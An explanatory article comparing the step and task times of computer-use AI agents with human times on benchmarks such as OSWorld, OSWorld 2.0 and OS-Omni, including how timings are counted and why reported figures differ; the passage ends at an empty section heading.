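# How long computer-use agents take per step and per task, compared with people

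## How an agent takes a step and how its time is counted

A computer-use agent is an AI system that completes tasks by operating a graphical interface with mouse and keyboard actions, usually working from screenshots. A user might ask it to duplicate two slides, export a spreadsheet or file an expense claim, and it would use the same windows and menus as a person. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all offer models that can do this. Researchers have mostly tested whether these agents finish their tasks and have paid less attention to how long they take.

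Published times vary widely. *OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2026), first circulated in 2025, found that agents could need tens of minutes for tasks that take a person a few. By September 2026, results were mixed. In *CUA-Speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026), some configurations (a model with particular settings and surrounding software) had a mean time on short desktop tasks below the published human median, while many others were several times slower. Comparing these figures requires knowing what an agent does in each step and what each team included in its timing.

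### One step, from screenshot to screenshot

An agent consists of a model and a harness. The model takes in text and images and returns text. The harness is the software around the model that builds its prompts, keeps its history and carries out its actions. The model has no direct connection to the screen or mouse, so everything passes through the harness.

In one task from the OSWorld benchmark (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a presentation is open and the user wants a copy of the last two slides. The harness first captures a screenshot of the whole desktop, typically at 1920 by 1080 pixels. Some harnesses add an accessibility tree, a structured text list of the elements in a window, with their names and roles.

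The harness then calls the model, sending it the screenshot, the user's instruction and some record of earlier steps. The model first reads this prompt (prefill) and then generates its output one token, a short fragment of text, at a time (decoding). Many models have a reasoning effort setting that controls how much they reason before they answer.

The answer names an action, which is one input to the computer, such as a click, a key press or the typing of one string. In the slide task, the first action might be a click on the last slide in the side panel. The computer needs screen coordinates for that click, and finding them from a description of the target is called grounding. Many models do their own grounding. Models that use Google's *Computer use* tool give positions on a 1,000 by 1,000 grid, whatever the screen size, and the harness converts them to pixels. On a 1440 by 900 display,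 a click at 450 across and 120 down lands on pixel (648, 108). Other agents send a written description of the target to a second, smaller model, which returns the coordinates.

The harness then executes the click and waits, because the application needs time to respond. Most harnesses pause for a fixed time. Aggarwal and colleagues found a two-second pause after every action in the standard OSWorld software, and Google's sample code for browsers waits for the page to load and then for one more second. After the pause, the harness captures a new screenshot and the next step begins. Step latency is the time from one of these screenshots to the next.

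A model can also return several actions in one response. Anthropic's *Computer use tool* documentation gives the example of a click, some typing and a screenshot request. The harness runs the actions in order and stops at the first failure, since later actions usually depend on earlier ones. A batch is a set of actions issued together, with no new screenshot between them. A step is one pass of the loop, whether it contains one action or a batch.

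The loop ends when the model returns no further action or the agent reaches a limit. OSWorld also lets agents signal that a task is done or infeasible.

Some agents follow the same outer loop as simpler designs but make more than one model call per step. Abhyankar and colleagues traced two open-source agents from 2025 stage by stage. Agent S2 calls a large model to plan the action, uses a smaller model for grounding, executes the action, and then calls the large model again to reflect on whether it worked. GTA1 makes several planning calls in parallel, uses a judge model to pick one of the proposed actions, and then grounds and executes that action, with no reflection stage.

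### The sum behind a task time

Task time is the time from giving the agent its instruction to the moment it stops, whether or not it succeeded. For a task of *N* steps it is the sum of four parts in each step:

$$T = \sum_{i=1}^{N} (o_i + m_i + x_i + w_i)$$

Here *o* is the time to capture and deliver the screenshot, *m* is the time for all model calls (including any separate grounding, judging or reflection call), *x* is the time to execute the actions, and *w* is the time spent waiting for the interface. Task time is roughly the number of steps multiplied by the mean step latency. This is an approximation because some work happens outside the repeated steps. For instance, Agent S2 looks up similar past tasks once, before its first step.

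Aggarwal and colleagues divide the same total into environment time and agent time. Environment time covers carrying out actions, waiting for the interface and returning screenshots. Agent time covers everything else, namely model requests and the agent's own processing. Any pause the model calls for counts as environment time.

In this invented example, two configurations of an agent attempt the same task on the same machine. One reasons little and finishes each model call quickly, but it often misses its target and has to repeat actions. The other reasons more carefully, takes more than twice as long per model call, and rarely has to repeat an action.

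| Invented example | Quick configuration | Careful configuration |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshot | 0.5 s | 0.5 s |
| Model call | 3 s | 7 s |
| Execution | 0.5 s | 0.5 s |
| Wait | 2 s | 2 s |
| Step latency | 6 s | 10 s |
| Number of steps | 20 | 9 |
| Task time | 120 s | 90 s |

The careful configuration finishes half a minute sooner although each of its steps is slower. Its nine model calls take seven seconds each, or 63 seconds in total, compared with 60 for the quick configuration. It saves time by avoiding eleven rounds of screenshots, execution and waiting. At these latencies, the careful configuration finishes sooner as long as it needs fewer than 12 steps.

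Real runs can show the same pattern. Aggarwal and colleagues ran one configuration five times on a spreadsheet task of cleaning up a column of film titles, and every run earned full credit. In one run, the agent entered separate formulas for successive rows and took 7 steps and 97.4 seconds (about 14 seconds per step). In another, it filled the whole range with one formula and took 2 steps and 40.3 seconds (about 20 seconds per step).

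Multiplying the mean number of steps by the mean latency per step can underestimate the mean task time. If one task takes 5 steps at 4 seconds each and another takes 25 steps at 8 seconds each, the mean task time is 110 seconds, but the mean number of steps (15) times the mean latency (6 seconds) is only 90 seconds. The product is too low whenever longer tasks also have slower steps. This is a realistic concern because Abhyankar and colleagues found that model calls slowed down as a task went on.

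### OSWorld and OSWorld 2.0

Most of the published timings come from two benchmarks. OSWorld has 369 short tasks on a Linux desktop, using ordinary programs such as a web browser, an email client and an office suite. Each task starts from a prepared state with the relevant files in place. When the agent stops, a script written for that task checks only the final state, for example by opening the saved spreadsheet or testing whether the browser's cookies are gone, so the agent may take any route to that state.

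OSWorld 2.0 has 108 much longer tasks, which take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. The lead example in *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) requires the agent to file an expense claim from receipts scattered across email and bank records, notice a new message that changes the claim, and ask the user about an inconsistency. The scoring checks the final state against an average of 27 checkpoints per task and gives both a strict result (every checkpoint passed) and a partial score.

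The research group Epoch AI judged that about 15% of the tasks in the original OSWorld need only a terminal, and that in a further 30% commands and scripts could replace much of the intended clicking. A fast time on OSWorld therefore does not necessarily mean that an agent uses a graphical interface quickly. Epoch AI also found serious errors in about 10% of the tasks. In July 2025 the team behind the benchmark released a corrected version, described in XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025). According to Epoch AI, it changed most of the instructions and checking scripts, so times from before and after that date come from somewhat different tests.

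Timing studies also tend to use only part of a benchmark. Abhyankar and colleagues timed their two agents on 39 OSWorld tasks. Aggarwal and colleagues removed the tasks that depend on live websites, which left 295, and then chose 50 whose pattern of scores resembled that of the whole set. They did not use task times in the selection. When they tested the method on configurations not used in the selection, the mean task time on the 50 tasks differed from the mean on all 295 by an average of 31 seconds. This difference matters little when comparing two agents on the same 50 tasks, but it matters a good deal when comparing a mean from the 50 with a figure from the full benchmark, such as the human median. Chance variation between runs is much smaller. Five repeats of one configuration on the 50 tasks gave means with a standard deviation of about 2 seconds.

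### Choices that change a reported time

Aggarwal and colleagues start the clock when the agent receives the instruction and stop it when the agent terminates or reaches a limit. They exclude the setup before each OSWorld task, when the software starts a virtual machine, downloads files and opens applications, and the checking script that runs afterwards. They also exclude the time to load a model or wait for a free machine. Their times do include any delay on the model provider's servers, which the provider can change at any time, so repeating the test months later could give different times for the same model.

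Failed attempts can lower an average time if the agent gives up early, or raise it if the agent keeps trying until it reaches the limit. The main averages in *CUA-Speedrun* include unsuccessful attempts, so each time should be read alongside the agent's score. The open-weight model GLM-5V Turbo, for example, scored 1.5% on the OSWorld 2.0 tasks, so its mean time there comes almost entirely from failed attempts. Aggarwal and colleagues addressed this for three models on OSWorld 2.0 by comparing settings only on tasks that succeeded under all of them. This reduced the number of usable tasks from 52 to 13 for one model, 5 for another and 2 for the third, and the remaining tasks were probably easy ones, since every setting could solve them.

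The published human figure for OSWorld is a median and most agent figures are means, so comparing them tends to make agents look slower than comparing medians would. A few very long runs raise a mean but barely change a median. If nine tasks take one minute each and a tenth takes fifteen, for example, the mean is 2.4 minutes and the median is one. The median describes a typical task, but someone who has to pay for or wait through the whole set needs the mean.

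A step limit caps how long a failing agent can run, but it can also stop an agent that would have succeeded with more steps. Xie and colleagues allowed 15 steps in 2024. The two agents in *OSWorld-Human* had limits of 50 and 100, and the main results for *OSWorld 2.0* use 500. One of the 39 tasks in *OSWorld-Human* was to create a restricted user account on a server. Agent S2 completed it on its fiftieth and last permitted step. Under the 2024 limit, the same run would have been averaged in as a failure less than a third as long. Raising the limit can therefore increase both the success rate and the mean task time without any change in the agent.

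The term "step" causes the most confusion because it can cover one action or several. Aggarwal and colleagues count one request containing keyboard, mouse or wait actions as a step. Clicking a field, typing and pressing Enter is therefore one step if the agent sends all three together, and three if it sends them separately. The results for *OSWorld 2.0* list steps separately from tool calls (individual requests to operate the computer), and an agent can take fewer steps while making more tool calls. With batching, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 103 steps and 482 tool calls per task, compared with 191 of each when it made one call per step.

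Code makes it even less clear what counts as one step. OpenAI recommends that developers let its GPT-6 Astra model operate a computer by writing short programs, and one program can contain many actions, loops and conditions. The original OSWorld also allowed loops inside a single action.

Some models appear several times faster or slower depending on the unit used. In tests by Aggarwal and colleagues, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 averaged 417 seconds per OSWorld task at its highest reasoning effort. In that time it produced 26 responses, which contained 70 batches and 146 individual actions. That is 16 seconds per response, 6 seconds per batch or just under 3 seconds per action.

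## How long people take on the same tasks

The human times that researchers compare with agent times vary a good deal in quality. Some come from timing people at work, some are estimates, and a few are only expectations. For example, Abhyankar and colleagues reported that an agent took 12 minutes to double the line spacing of two paragraphs, and wrote that a typical user should need less than 30 seconds. The 30-second figure is an expectation, but it can be checked with a long-established method for predicting how long people take to do computer tasks.

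### Predicting a practised user's time

The keystroke-level model, which Stuart Card, Thomas Moran and Allen Newell published in 1980, predicts how long a practised person needs for a routine task when nothing goes wrong. An analyst lists every small operation in the task, looks up a standard time for each and adds up the times.

| Operation | Standard time |
|---|---|
| Pressing a key | 0.28 s |
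| Pointing at a target with the mouse | 1.1 s |
| Pressing or releasing a mouse button | 0.1 s |
| Moving a hand between keyboard and mouse | 0.4 s |
| Mental preparation | 1.35 s |

Mental preparation means a routine pause to do something like remember a file name or find a button. Card, Moran and Newell, in *The Keystroke-Level Model*, explain that these pauses depend on the user's knowledge and skill, so an analyst cannot work them out from the physical actions alone. Kieras (1993), in *Using the Keystroke-Level Model to Estimate Execution Times*, advises adding one pause whenever the user starts a task, recalls a command, looks for something on the screen or checks a result. He also uses a slightly shorter pause of 1.2 seconds.

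Suppose the user in the line-spacing task has a hand on the mouse and knows that the command is in a submenu of the Format menu.

| What the user does | Operations | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Decides what to do | Pause | 1.35 s |
| Finds the first paragraph and points to its start | Pause, point | 2.45 s |
| Drags to the end of the second paragraph | Press, point, release | 1.30 s |
| Finds and opens the Format menu | Pause, point, click | 2.65 s |
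| Finds and opens the spacing submenu | Pause, point, click | 2.65 s |
| Finds and clicks double spacing | Pause, point, click | 2.65 s |
| Checks the result | Pause | 1.35 s |
| Moves a hand to the keyboard and saves with a two-key shortcut | Move hand, two keys | 0.96 s |
| **Total** | | **15.36 s** |

The prediction is about 15 seconds, so "under 30 seconds" is a reasonable figure for someone who knows the program. The six pauses take up more than half of the 15 seconds.

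Experience matters mainly because it removes pauses. Kieras works through the deletion of a file on a Macintosh by dragging its icon to the trash. The hand movements alone take 3.5 seconds. An experienced user pauses twice, which brings the total to 5.9 seconds. A new user makes the same movements but stops to find each icon and to check that each action worked. That adds seven pauses and brings the total to 11.9 seconds. (Kieras prints 12.6, but the listed operations add up to 11.9.)

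The standard times are more than forty years old, and people now type faster. Burns, Ritter and Zhang (2016), in *Using Naturalistic Typing to Update Architecture Typing Constants*, logged the ordinary computer use of 45 students and staff at Penn State University. A keystroke took about 0.195 seconds on average. Moving a hand from keyboard to mouse took 0.16 seconds, and moving it back took 0.32 seconds. The typing figure depends on the longest pause that counts as continuous typing, which Burns and colleagues set at two seconds. Using these newer values would take only about a quarter of a second off the time for the line-spacing task, because most of that time is spent pointing and thinking.

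Researchers still use the original values. *From topology-optimization brief to solver-checked release* (November 2026) applied them to compare the human effort of operating an engineering design program by hand with that of reviewing an AI agent's proposals. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) uses the model's split between thinking and physical operation to compare people and agents in text-based interfaces, but does not add up times to predict a total.

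The model has limits as a human baseline. When Card and colleagues compared its predictions with measured times, the root-mean-square error was 21%. More importantly, it covers only the execution of a task that the user already knows how to do. Benchmark tasks often require people to work out what to do in a program they have never used, so researchers have to time real attempts.

### OSWorld: students new to the software

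The human completion time that researchers quote most often is the OSWorld median of 111.94 seconds per task. Xie and colleagues measured it with computer science majors who had basic software skills but had not seen the tasks or programs before. The students completed 72.36% of the tasks correctly, which corresponds to 267 of 369 and suggests one attempt per task.

These students took far longer than the keystroke-level model would predict for a practised user. According to Epoch AI, the median OSWorld task needs at least six actions. If each action means finding a target, pointing at it and clicking, a practised user would need about 16 seconds. The comparison is rough because some actions involve typing, and the median time and median number of actions may come from different tasks. Still, the students probably spent most of their 112 seconds on something other than the minimum actions,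 such as reading, searching menus, trying things that did not work and waiting for the program.

Impossible tasks may have added to this. OSWorld deliberately includes 30 of them, some of which ask for a feature that does not exist. Someone who knows the program may recognize such a task at once, while a newcomer has to search until they are reasonably sure.

Many tasks took people 900 seconds or more, so the mean human time must have been well above the median. The mean would be the fairer comparison with agents' mean times. If one task in ten took 900 seconds, those tasks alone would contribute 90 seconds to the mean.

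Success rates varied little between types of software. The students completed 70.5% of tasks in everyday programs such as the browser and email client, 73.5% in a code editor and an image editor, and 73.3% of tasks that combined several programs. Completion time depended much more on the kind of task. Xie and colleagues also tested people on 100 tasks from WebArena, an older benchmark that uses only websites. The median time was 35.38 seconds, less than a third of the OSWorld median, and people succeeded on 88% of the tasks.

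The human times date from 2024, before OSWorld was corrected. Clearer instructions would probably have made the students faster and more successful, but the published median isn't enough to estimate by how much.

### OSWorld 2.0: estimates from two annotators

The human figure for OSWorld 2.0, a median of about 1.6 hours, is based on much weaker evidence. The appendix to *OSWorld 2.0* says two annotators timed each task, but each gave a range, such as "10–30 min" or "2–5 hours", rather than an exact time. The recorded time is the geometric mean of the midpoints of the two ranges (the square root of their product). If one annotator chose 1–2 hours and the other 2–5 hours, the midpoints would be 90 and 210 minutes, and the recorded time would be about 137 minutes.

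The main text therefore calls the result an estimated completion time for a skilled user. The estimates are probably better than guesses, because two annotators worked through every task from start to finish as part of the quality checks. But they are still coarse. When both annotators chose 2–5 hours, the recorded time was 3.5 hours, though the true time could have been more than 40% lower or higher and still fallen within that range. There were also so few possible answers that many tasks ended up with identical times.

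These estimates are good enough to show that OSWorld 2.0 tasks are far longer than the original ones. Nearly 70% of the tasks are estimated to take more than an hour, and the longest is estimated to take six. The estimates are less suitable for calculating how much faster or slower an agent is than a person on a particular task. Epoch AI gives the 1.6 hours as the time a skilled human takes without mentioning that it is an estimate, so readers can easily mistake it for a measurement.

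*OSWorld 2.0* also puts its median at about 48 times that of the original benchmark, but this compares estimated times for skilled users with the original's measured times for newcomers. Skilled users would presumably have finished the original tasks in less than two minutes, so the ratio would probably be larger if both medians were for the same group of people.

### OS-Omni: steps and seconds on five platforms

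The most detailed human timings come from *OS-Omni* (Shen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026), which introduced a benchmark of 300 tasks in November 2026. There are 48 tasks each for Windows, Linux, macOS, iOS, Android and the web, and 12 that combine a desktop computer with an Android phone. The participants had basic software skills and had not seen the tasks before. The team recorded the elapsed time and number of interaction steps for each attempt.

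Across the five operating systems, people took an average of 67.54 steps and 200.97 seconds per task, or about 3 seconds per step. The table below gives the results by platform, with time per step calculated by dividing average time by average steps. Windows, Linux and iOS share a row, with times and steps calculated by removing macOS and Android from the overall averages.

| Platform | Success | Steps per task | Time per task | Time per step |
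|---|---|---|---|---|
| macOS | 79.8% | 89.4 | 165.4 s | 1.85 s |
| Windows, Linux and iOS | 76.1% | 67.5 | 210.8 s | 3.12 s |
| Android | 72.6% | 45.6 | 207.0 s | 4.54 s |
| All five | 76.1% | 67.5 | 201.0 s | 2.98 s |

The overall human success rate that Shen and colleagues report is slightly higher, at 77.3%. It includes the web tasks (76.9%) and the tasks that combine two devices (83.3%), which the average time and step count leave out.

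Three seconds per step is close to the 2.65 seconds that the keystroke-level model gives for finding a target, pointing at it and clicking. But the time per step differs greatly between platforms. People took nearly twice as many steps on macOS as on Android and still finished about 42 seconds sooner, so no single time per step could predict both results.

Shen and colleagues attribute this to differences in how quickly each platform responds, how long it takes to start and navigate applications, and how much users have to inspect files and check that their changes were saved. Opening an application may take one tap and several seconds of waiting, whereas a skilled typist can press ten keys in the same time. The macOS and Android users also did different tasks. The team compared expected human step counts across platforms and revised tasks to reduce large differences, but the measured counts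 still differed by a factor of almost two.

Part of the variation may come from how the team counted steps, because the paper does not define a human interaction step. In one of its examples, an agent clicks a spreadsheet cell, types the formula =SUM(B2:B9) and presses Enter, all in a single response. To do the same, a person would find and click the cell, move a hand to the keyboard, recall the formula and press 12 keys, ignoring Shift. The keystroke-level model predicts that this would take 7.8 seconds. That is 13 steps of 0.6 seconds if each click and keystroke counts separately, three steps of 2.6 seconds if typing the formula counts as one action, or one step of 7.8 seconds if everything in the agent's response counts as a single step.

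For this reason, the human figure of 3 seconds per step can't be used directly as a target for an agent's step latency. An agent that spends 8 seconds on a step could be slower than a person if the step is one click, or about as fast if the step enters the whole formula. Task times avoid this problem because the person and the agent start with the same request and must reach the same final state.

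Shen and colleagues compare their 67.54 human steps with a figure of 15.0 for the original OSWorld. The 15.0 may be the 15-step limit that Xie and colleagues imposed on agents rather than a count of human steps, so dividing OSWorld's median time by 15 would not give a reliable human time per step. Shen and colleagues also describe their average time as 1.8 times the OSWorld figure, but theirs is a mean and the OSWorld figure is a median. Because OSWorld's times have a long upper tail, the difference between the two means could be much smaller.

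### Experience, reading time and failed attempts

The same agent can look fast or slow depending on who it is compared with. OSWorld and OS-Omni used people who were new to the tasks. The estimates for OSWorld 2.0 are for skilled users, and OSExpert-Eval compares agents with practised experts. A comparison with practised users is useful to someone who files expense claims every week, but someone who needs to edit one image in an unfamiliar program is more like the OSWorld students.

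The newcomers were not typical of the public either. The OSWorld students were majoring in computer science, and people with less technical training might take longer. Practice would shorten the times, but a single attempt by a newcomer cannot capture this. A person who does the same task ten times learns where everything is and stops checking every step, and Kieras's example suggests that this alone can halve the time.

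An agent's task time also includes processing the instruction, while a person's time may not include reading it. Xie and colleagues recorded the time required to complete each task, which could start before or after the student read the request. Many OSWorld requests are only a sentence long, so a few seconds of reading would barely change the median of 112 seconds. Those seconds would matter much more in a comparison with the 15-second prediction for line spacing, which leaves reading out. In OSWorld 2.0 workflows, finding and reading receipts, messages and guidelines is a large part of the task, so a human time that left it out would be far too low.

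Human failures also affect the averages. The OSWorld students failed 102 tasks, and it is unclear whether the median includes those attempts. Some failures were probably not the students' fault, because Epoch AI later found errors in about a tenth of the tasks. In OS-Omni, though, people completed 74.6% of the Linux tasks while the model Gemini 4 Argon completed 95.8%, so most of the tasks that people failed were clearly possible. The human results on these benchmarks therefore show how particular newcomers performed, and careful or experienced users could do better.

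One way to account for failures is to divide the mean time by the success rate, which gives the total time spent per completed task. Shen and colleagues recorded a time for every human attempt, so their mean presumably includes failures. On the five operating systems, people took 201 seconds on average and succeeded 76.1% of the time, which works out to about 264 seconds per completed task. The same calculation would penalise an agent that stops early without finishing.

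## How long agents take per step and per task

The first timing studies reported tasks that took agents tens of minutes. By September 2026, the best configurations averaged about a minute and a half on short desktop tasks. Agents became much faster, but part of the change is due to the studies using different tasks, machines and people for comparison.

### Early timings from 2025

Abhyankar and colleagues ran Agent S2 and GTA1, then two of the leading open-source agents, on a 39-task sample supplied with OSWorld. Agent S2 used GPT-4.1 for planning and reflection, and GTA1 used o3 for planning and judging (both 2025 OpenAI models). The small grounding models ran separately, and the team recorded a timing trace of every run.

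An agent took 12 minutes to double-space two paragraphs, at least 24 times the 30 seconds expected of a typical user. That is nearly 50 times the keystroke-level prediction of about 15 seconds for someone who knows the program.

Creating the restricted user account took far longer. Agent S2 finished in 50 steps and a little over 40 minutes, or roughly 48 seconds per step. GTA1 needed 54 steps and almost twice the time, or close to 90 seconds per step. It was just as slow per step when it tried and failed to change a browser's default search engine, spending 27 minutes on one stretch of 18 steps.

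Each of these steps carried out one action, and the keystroke-level model estimates that a practised person takes 2.65 seconds to find a target and click it. However, these runs were long and model calls slowed down as a run went on, so the average step on a shorter task was probably quicker. The best-known figures from this study come from single tasks rather than averages over all 39, so they are good evidence of how slow an agent could be in 2025 but weaker evidence of how slow it usually was.

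### Agents against people who know the task

*OSExpert* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared agents with people who knew the programs and had practised the tasks beforehand. Its benchmark, OSExpert-Eval, came out in March 2026 and has 113 tasks. Some chain several functions together in GIMP (an image editor) or LibreOffice (an office suite). Others use interfaces that agents had rarely or never encountered, namely the data visualisation tool Tableau and MiniWord, a text editor the team designed with an unusual layout. The rest need fine mouse control, such as tracing the outline of an object.

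Most of the tasks take an expert fewer than ten steps, and the longest takes 14. The team stopped every agent after 30 steps, ran the benchmark three times and averaged the durations over both successes and failures. The table gives the results in seconds.

| Tasks | Expert | Qwen-3-VL-8B | OpenCUA-7B | Computer-Use-Preview | Agent S3 | CoAct-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIMP, several functions | 18 | 139 | 169 | 252 | 998 | 1,260 |
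| LibreOffice, several functions | 25 | 136 | 193 | 240 | 1,231 | 1,104 |
| Tableau | 16 | 135 | 216 | 361 | 623 | 924 |
| MiniWord | 48 | 153 | 235 | 296 | 628 | 857 |
| GIMP, fine control | 22 | 83 | 162 | 256 | 702 | 911 |
| LibreOffice, fine control | 11 | 138 | 173 | 282 | 633 | 782 |

Liu and colleagues summarise the agents' times as 5 to 50 times the expert's, but the individual ratios range from about 3 (Qwen-3-VL-8B in MiniWord) to about 71 (CoAct-1 on fine control in LibreOffice). Agent S3 and CoAct-1, which are frameworks built around models, were by far the slowest. Agent S3 took 1,231 seconds in LibreOffice with a limit of 30 steps, so it averaged at least 41 seconds per step.

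None of these agents completed more than 10% of the tasks in any row. The times therefore mostly measure how long an agent kept trying before it failed or ran out of steps. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the ratios would have risen or fallen with the step limit.

The average time for their own agent depended heavily on when it gave up. The agent explores each program in advance, saving procedures that work and noting functions it could not master. One version averaged between 28 and 41 seconds across the six rows, and in MiniWord it was faster than the expert. But it completed only 25% to 37% of the tasks, and it had a rule to give up at once on requests that matched an earlier failure. Without that rule, its averages rose to between 61 and 91 seconds. These times exclude the exploration.

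The gap was smaller in a study of individual web controls, such as date pickers and sliders. *ComponentBench* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 2,910 tasks. In one task, the agent has to find the invoice table among three similar tables, filter it by payment status and currency, and apply the filters. People averaged 2.7 steps and 4.8 seconds per task. The fastest agent configuration took 3.7 times as long as the matching human recordings, which would be about 18 seconds on a task of average length.

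This baseline favours people because a human operator did every task twice, and Guan and colleagues kept the shorter recording after removing accidental resets. The tasks are also so short that an agent can save little time. If a single step takes an agent six seconds, it is already slower than a person who finishes the whole task in 4.8 seconds.

### Fifty desktop tasks on standard machines

Most earlier timings came from each team's own machines and software. In September 2026, Aggarwal and colleagues published a comparison that held these fixed as far as possible. They tested 56 configurations on 50 OSWorld tasks and 21 configurations on 52 OSWorld 2.0 tasks. Every desktop ran in the same type of virtual machine at the cloud company Modal, and the agent's software ran in a separate environment. The desktop shut down after 11 hours, and some agents also had a step limit.

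The team checked that the machines carried out actions correctly, because an agent that has to repeat a failed click or keystroke looks slower than it is. They used a test program that recorded the inputs it received and compared them with the ones requested. At first, 11 of 94 kinds of input failed. For example, a request to type "<" produced ">", and accented letters disappeared. Separately, the software for Gemini models turned a request to scroll down into a long scroll up. The team fixed these errors before the main tests.

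The table shows seven of the 56 configurations, from the fastest to the slowest. "Low", "max" and "xhigh" are reasoning effort settings. Scores include partial credit. The last two columns show the mean time divided by the mean number of steps or actions.

| Configuration | Score | Mean time | Steps | Actions | Time per step | Time per action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, low | 61.8% | 73.6 s | 10.1 | 37.7 | 7.3 s | 2.0 s |
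| Claude Opus 5, low | 87.6% | 85.9 s | 14.0 | 23.8 | 6.1 s | 3.6 s |
| GPT-6 Astra, low | 90.8% | 89.5 s | 5.9 | 19.1 | 15.3 s | 4.7 s |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low | 91.6% | 127.1 s | 16.6 | 20.0 | 7.7 s | 6.3 s |
| Kimi K3, max | 89.6% | 443.7 s | 11.7 | 53.6 | 37.9 s | 8.3 s |
| Muse Spark 1.2, xhigh | 69.6% | 720.9 s | 66.5 | 200.5 | 10.8 s | 3.6 s |
| GLM-5V Turbo, reasoning off | 57.8% | 752.4 s | 16.9 | 21.5 | 44.6 s | 35.0 s |

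Scores and times are only loosely related. Kimi K3 earned the same score as GPT-6 Astra at high effort (89.6%) but took 4.4 times as long. GPT-5.6 Luna had the shortest mean time but one of the lower scores. Dividing mean time by score gives 119 seconds per task's worth of credit for Luna, 99 for Astra and 98 for Claude Opus 5, so Luna is slower than both after adjusting for score.

Claude Opus 5 and Astra reached similar totals. Astra took about 15 seconds per step and Claude about six, but Astra put more than three actions into each step, while Claude put in fewer than two.

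An agent with a low time per action can still be slow to finish a task if it takes many actions. Muse Spark 1.2 and Claude both took 3.6 seconds per action, but Muse Spark 1.2 took more than eight times as many actions and more than eight times as long overall.

Aggarwal and colleagues repeated all 50 tasks five times with Astra and measured where the time went. The average task took 89.5 seconds, made up of 75.7 seconds of agent time (model requests and processing) and 13.8 seconds of environment time (carrying out actions, waiting and returning screenshots). With an average of 5.9 steps per task, each step took about 12.9 seconds of agent time and 2.4 seconds of environment time. If the desktop had responded instantly and Astra had behaved the same way, the average task would still have taken about 76 seconds.

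GLM-5V Turbo's position at the bottom of the table may be partly due to its servers. With reasoning on, it averaged 359 seconds, less than half its time with reasoning off, even though it took one more step and generated slightly more text. Because the amount of work was so similar, a difference in server speed or queueing is a likely explanation. Standardizing the desktop machines doesn't remove differences between the services that run the models.

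### Changes between model generations

In the same test, on the same desktops, GPT-6 Astra was 11% faster than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at low effort (89.5 seconds against 100.1) and 26% faster at medium effort (90.2 against 121.3). At the highest effort setting the two models share, Astra was 17% slower but scored ten percentage points higher.

Later versions of Meta's Muse Spark took longer on these tasks than version 1.1 and scored lower. At the highest setting, version 1.1 averaged 417 seconds and scored 79.6%, version 1.2 averaged 721 seconds and scored 69.6%, and version 1.3 averaged 612 seconds and scored 77.6%.

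It would therefore be a mistake to assume that each new model shortens the wait. The 56 configurations also predate some current models.

### Longer tasks

Agents took from about 15 minutes to well over an hour per task on OSWorld 2.0, compared with an estimated median of 1.6 hours for a skilled person. The table shows five of the 21 configurations that Aggarwal and colleagues tested.

| Configuration | Partial score | Mean time | Steps | Time per step | Share of 1.6 hours |
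|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, medium | 67.2% | 13.8 min | 45.5 | 18.2 s | 14% |
| GPT-6 Astra, high | 75.0% | 15.2 min | 51.3 | 17.8 s | 16% |
| Claude Opus 5, low | 52.1% | 23.1 min | 146.5 | 9.5 s | 24% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, medium | 59.9% | 34.2 min | 167.8 | 12.2 s | 36% |
| Kimi K3, max | 28.5% | 80.4 min | 66.4 | 72.7 s | 84% |

Astra at high effort took 914 seconds, about a sixth of the human estimate. All 21 configurations had a mean below 1.6 hours, but one of them, GLM-5V Turbo, failed nearly all its attempts.

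Astra's 75.0% also includes partial credit, so it fully completed a smaller share of the tasks. It earned full marks on 13 of the 52 tasks at every reasoning setting, so it completed at least a quarter of them at the high setting. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Hands Banks a Shortcut Around Billion-Dollar Core Rewrites*, even the best AI leaves more than two-thirds of such long jobs unfinished. A person who delegated such a job would often have to find and complete whatever was missing.

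On those 13 completed tasks, Astra's high setting averaged 817 seconds, or just under 14 minutes, so abandoned attempts don't fully explain its speed. But the completed tasks may well have been shorter than the rest. *OSWorld 2.0* found that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of tasks expected to take a person under 45 minutes, and none of those expected to take over 163 minutes. If Astra's 13 completed tasks would have taken a person 45 minutes each, Astra needed about 30% of the human time on them, rather than 16%.

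Astra's time grew much less than the human time between the two benchmarks. At high effort it averaged 101 seconds on OSWorld and 914 on OSWorld 2.0, a ninefold increase, while the human median rose about 48-fold. One reason is that Astra left some work unfinished. Another may be that agents can replace much of the clicking with code. *OSWorld 2.0* reports that GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, programming interfaces and direct file operations. A script can change 200 records in about the same time as two, while a person using on-screen forms has to change them one by one.

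OpenAI reports a much longer time per task for GPT-6 Astra than Aggarwal and colleagues measured. Its announcement of the model gives a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 at roughly 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. Aggarwal and colleagues measured 15 minutes for Astra at a similar score, and an average of 21 minutes even at its highest setting.

The two tests differed in several ways. OpenAI calls its times "latency simulations", which suggests that it calculated at least part of them instead of timing complete runs. According to PYMNTS, the company used an offline version of the benchmark, and it may have used more or harder tasks than the 52 in the other study. It is unclear which difference matters most. Astra takes less time than the human estimate in both tests, but the ratio is 0.16 in one and about 0.42 in the other.

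The announcement also describes an update to Codex, the harness in which OpenAI runs Astra. OpenAI reports that Astra with the updated harness completes tasks on Mind2Web, a benchmark of website tasks, 1.9 times as fast as the existing GPT-5.6 Sol product. OpenAI also says Astra can do many everyday tasks faster than the user can, but the 1.9 figure can't support this because it compares two OpenAI systems rather than Astra with people.

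Aggarwal and colleagues also timed Astra on two other sets of long tasks. On 38 tasks from MyPCBench, which covers personal-assistant work on a computer already signed in to the user's accounts, it averaged 8 to 10 minutes, depending on reasoning effort. On 26 tasks from CUA-World, many of them in specialist software for fields such as network security and medical records, it averaged 13 to 25 minutes. Scores ranged from 87% to 94%, but a language model graded these tasks, so the scores are harder to compare with those from OSWorld, which uses scripted checks.

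### How the totals compare with human times

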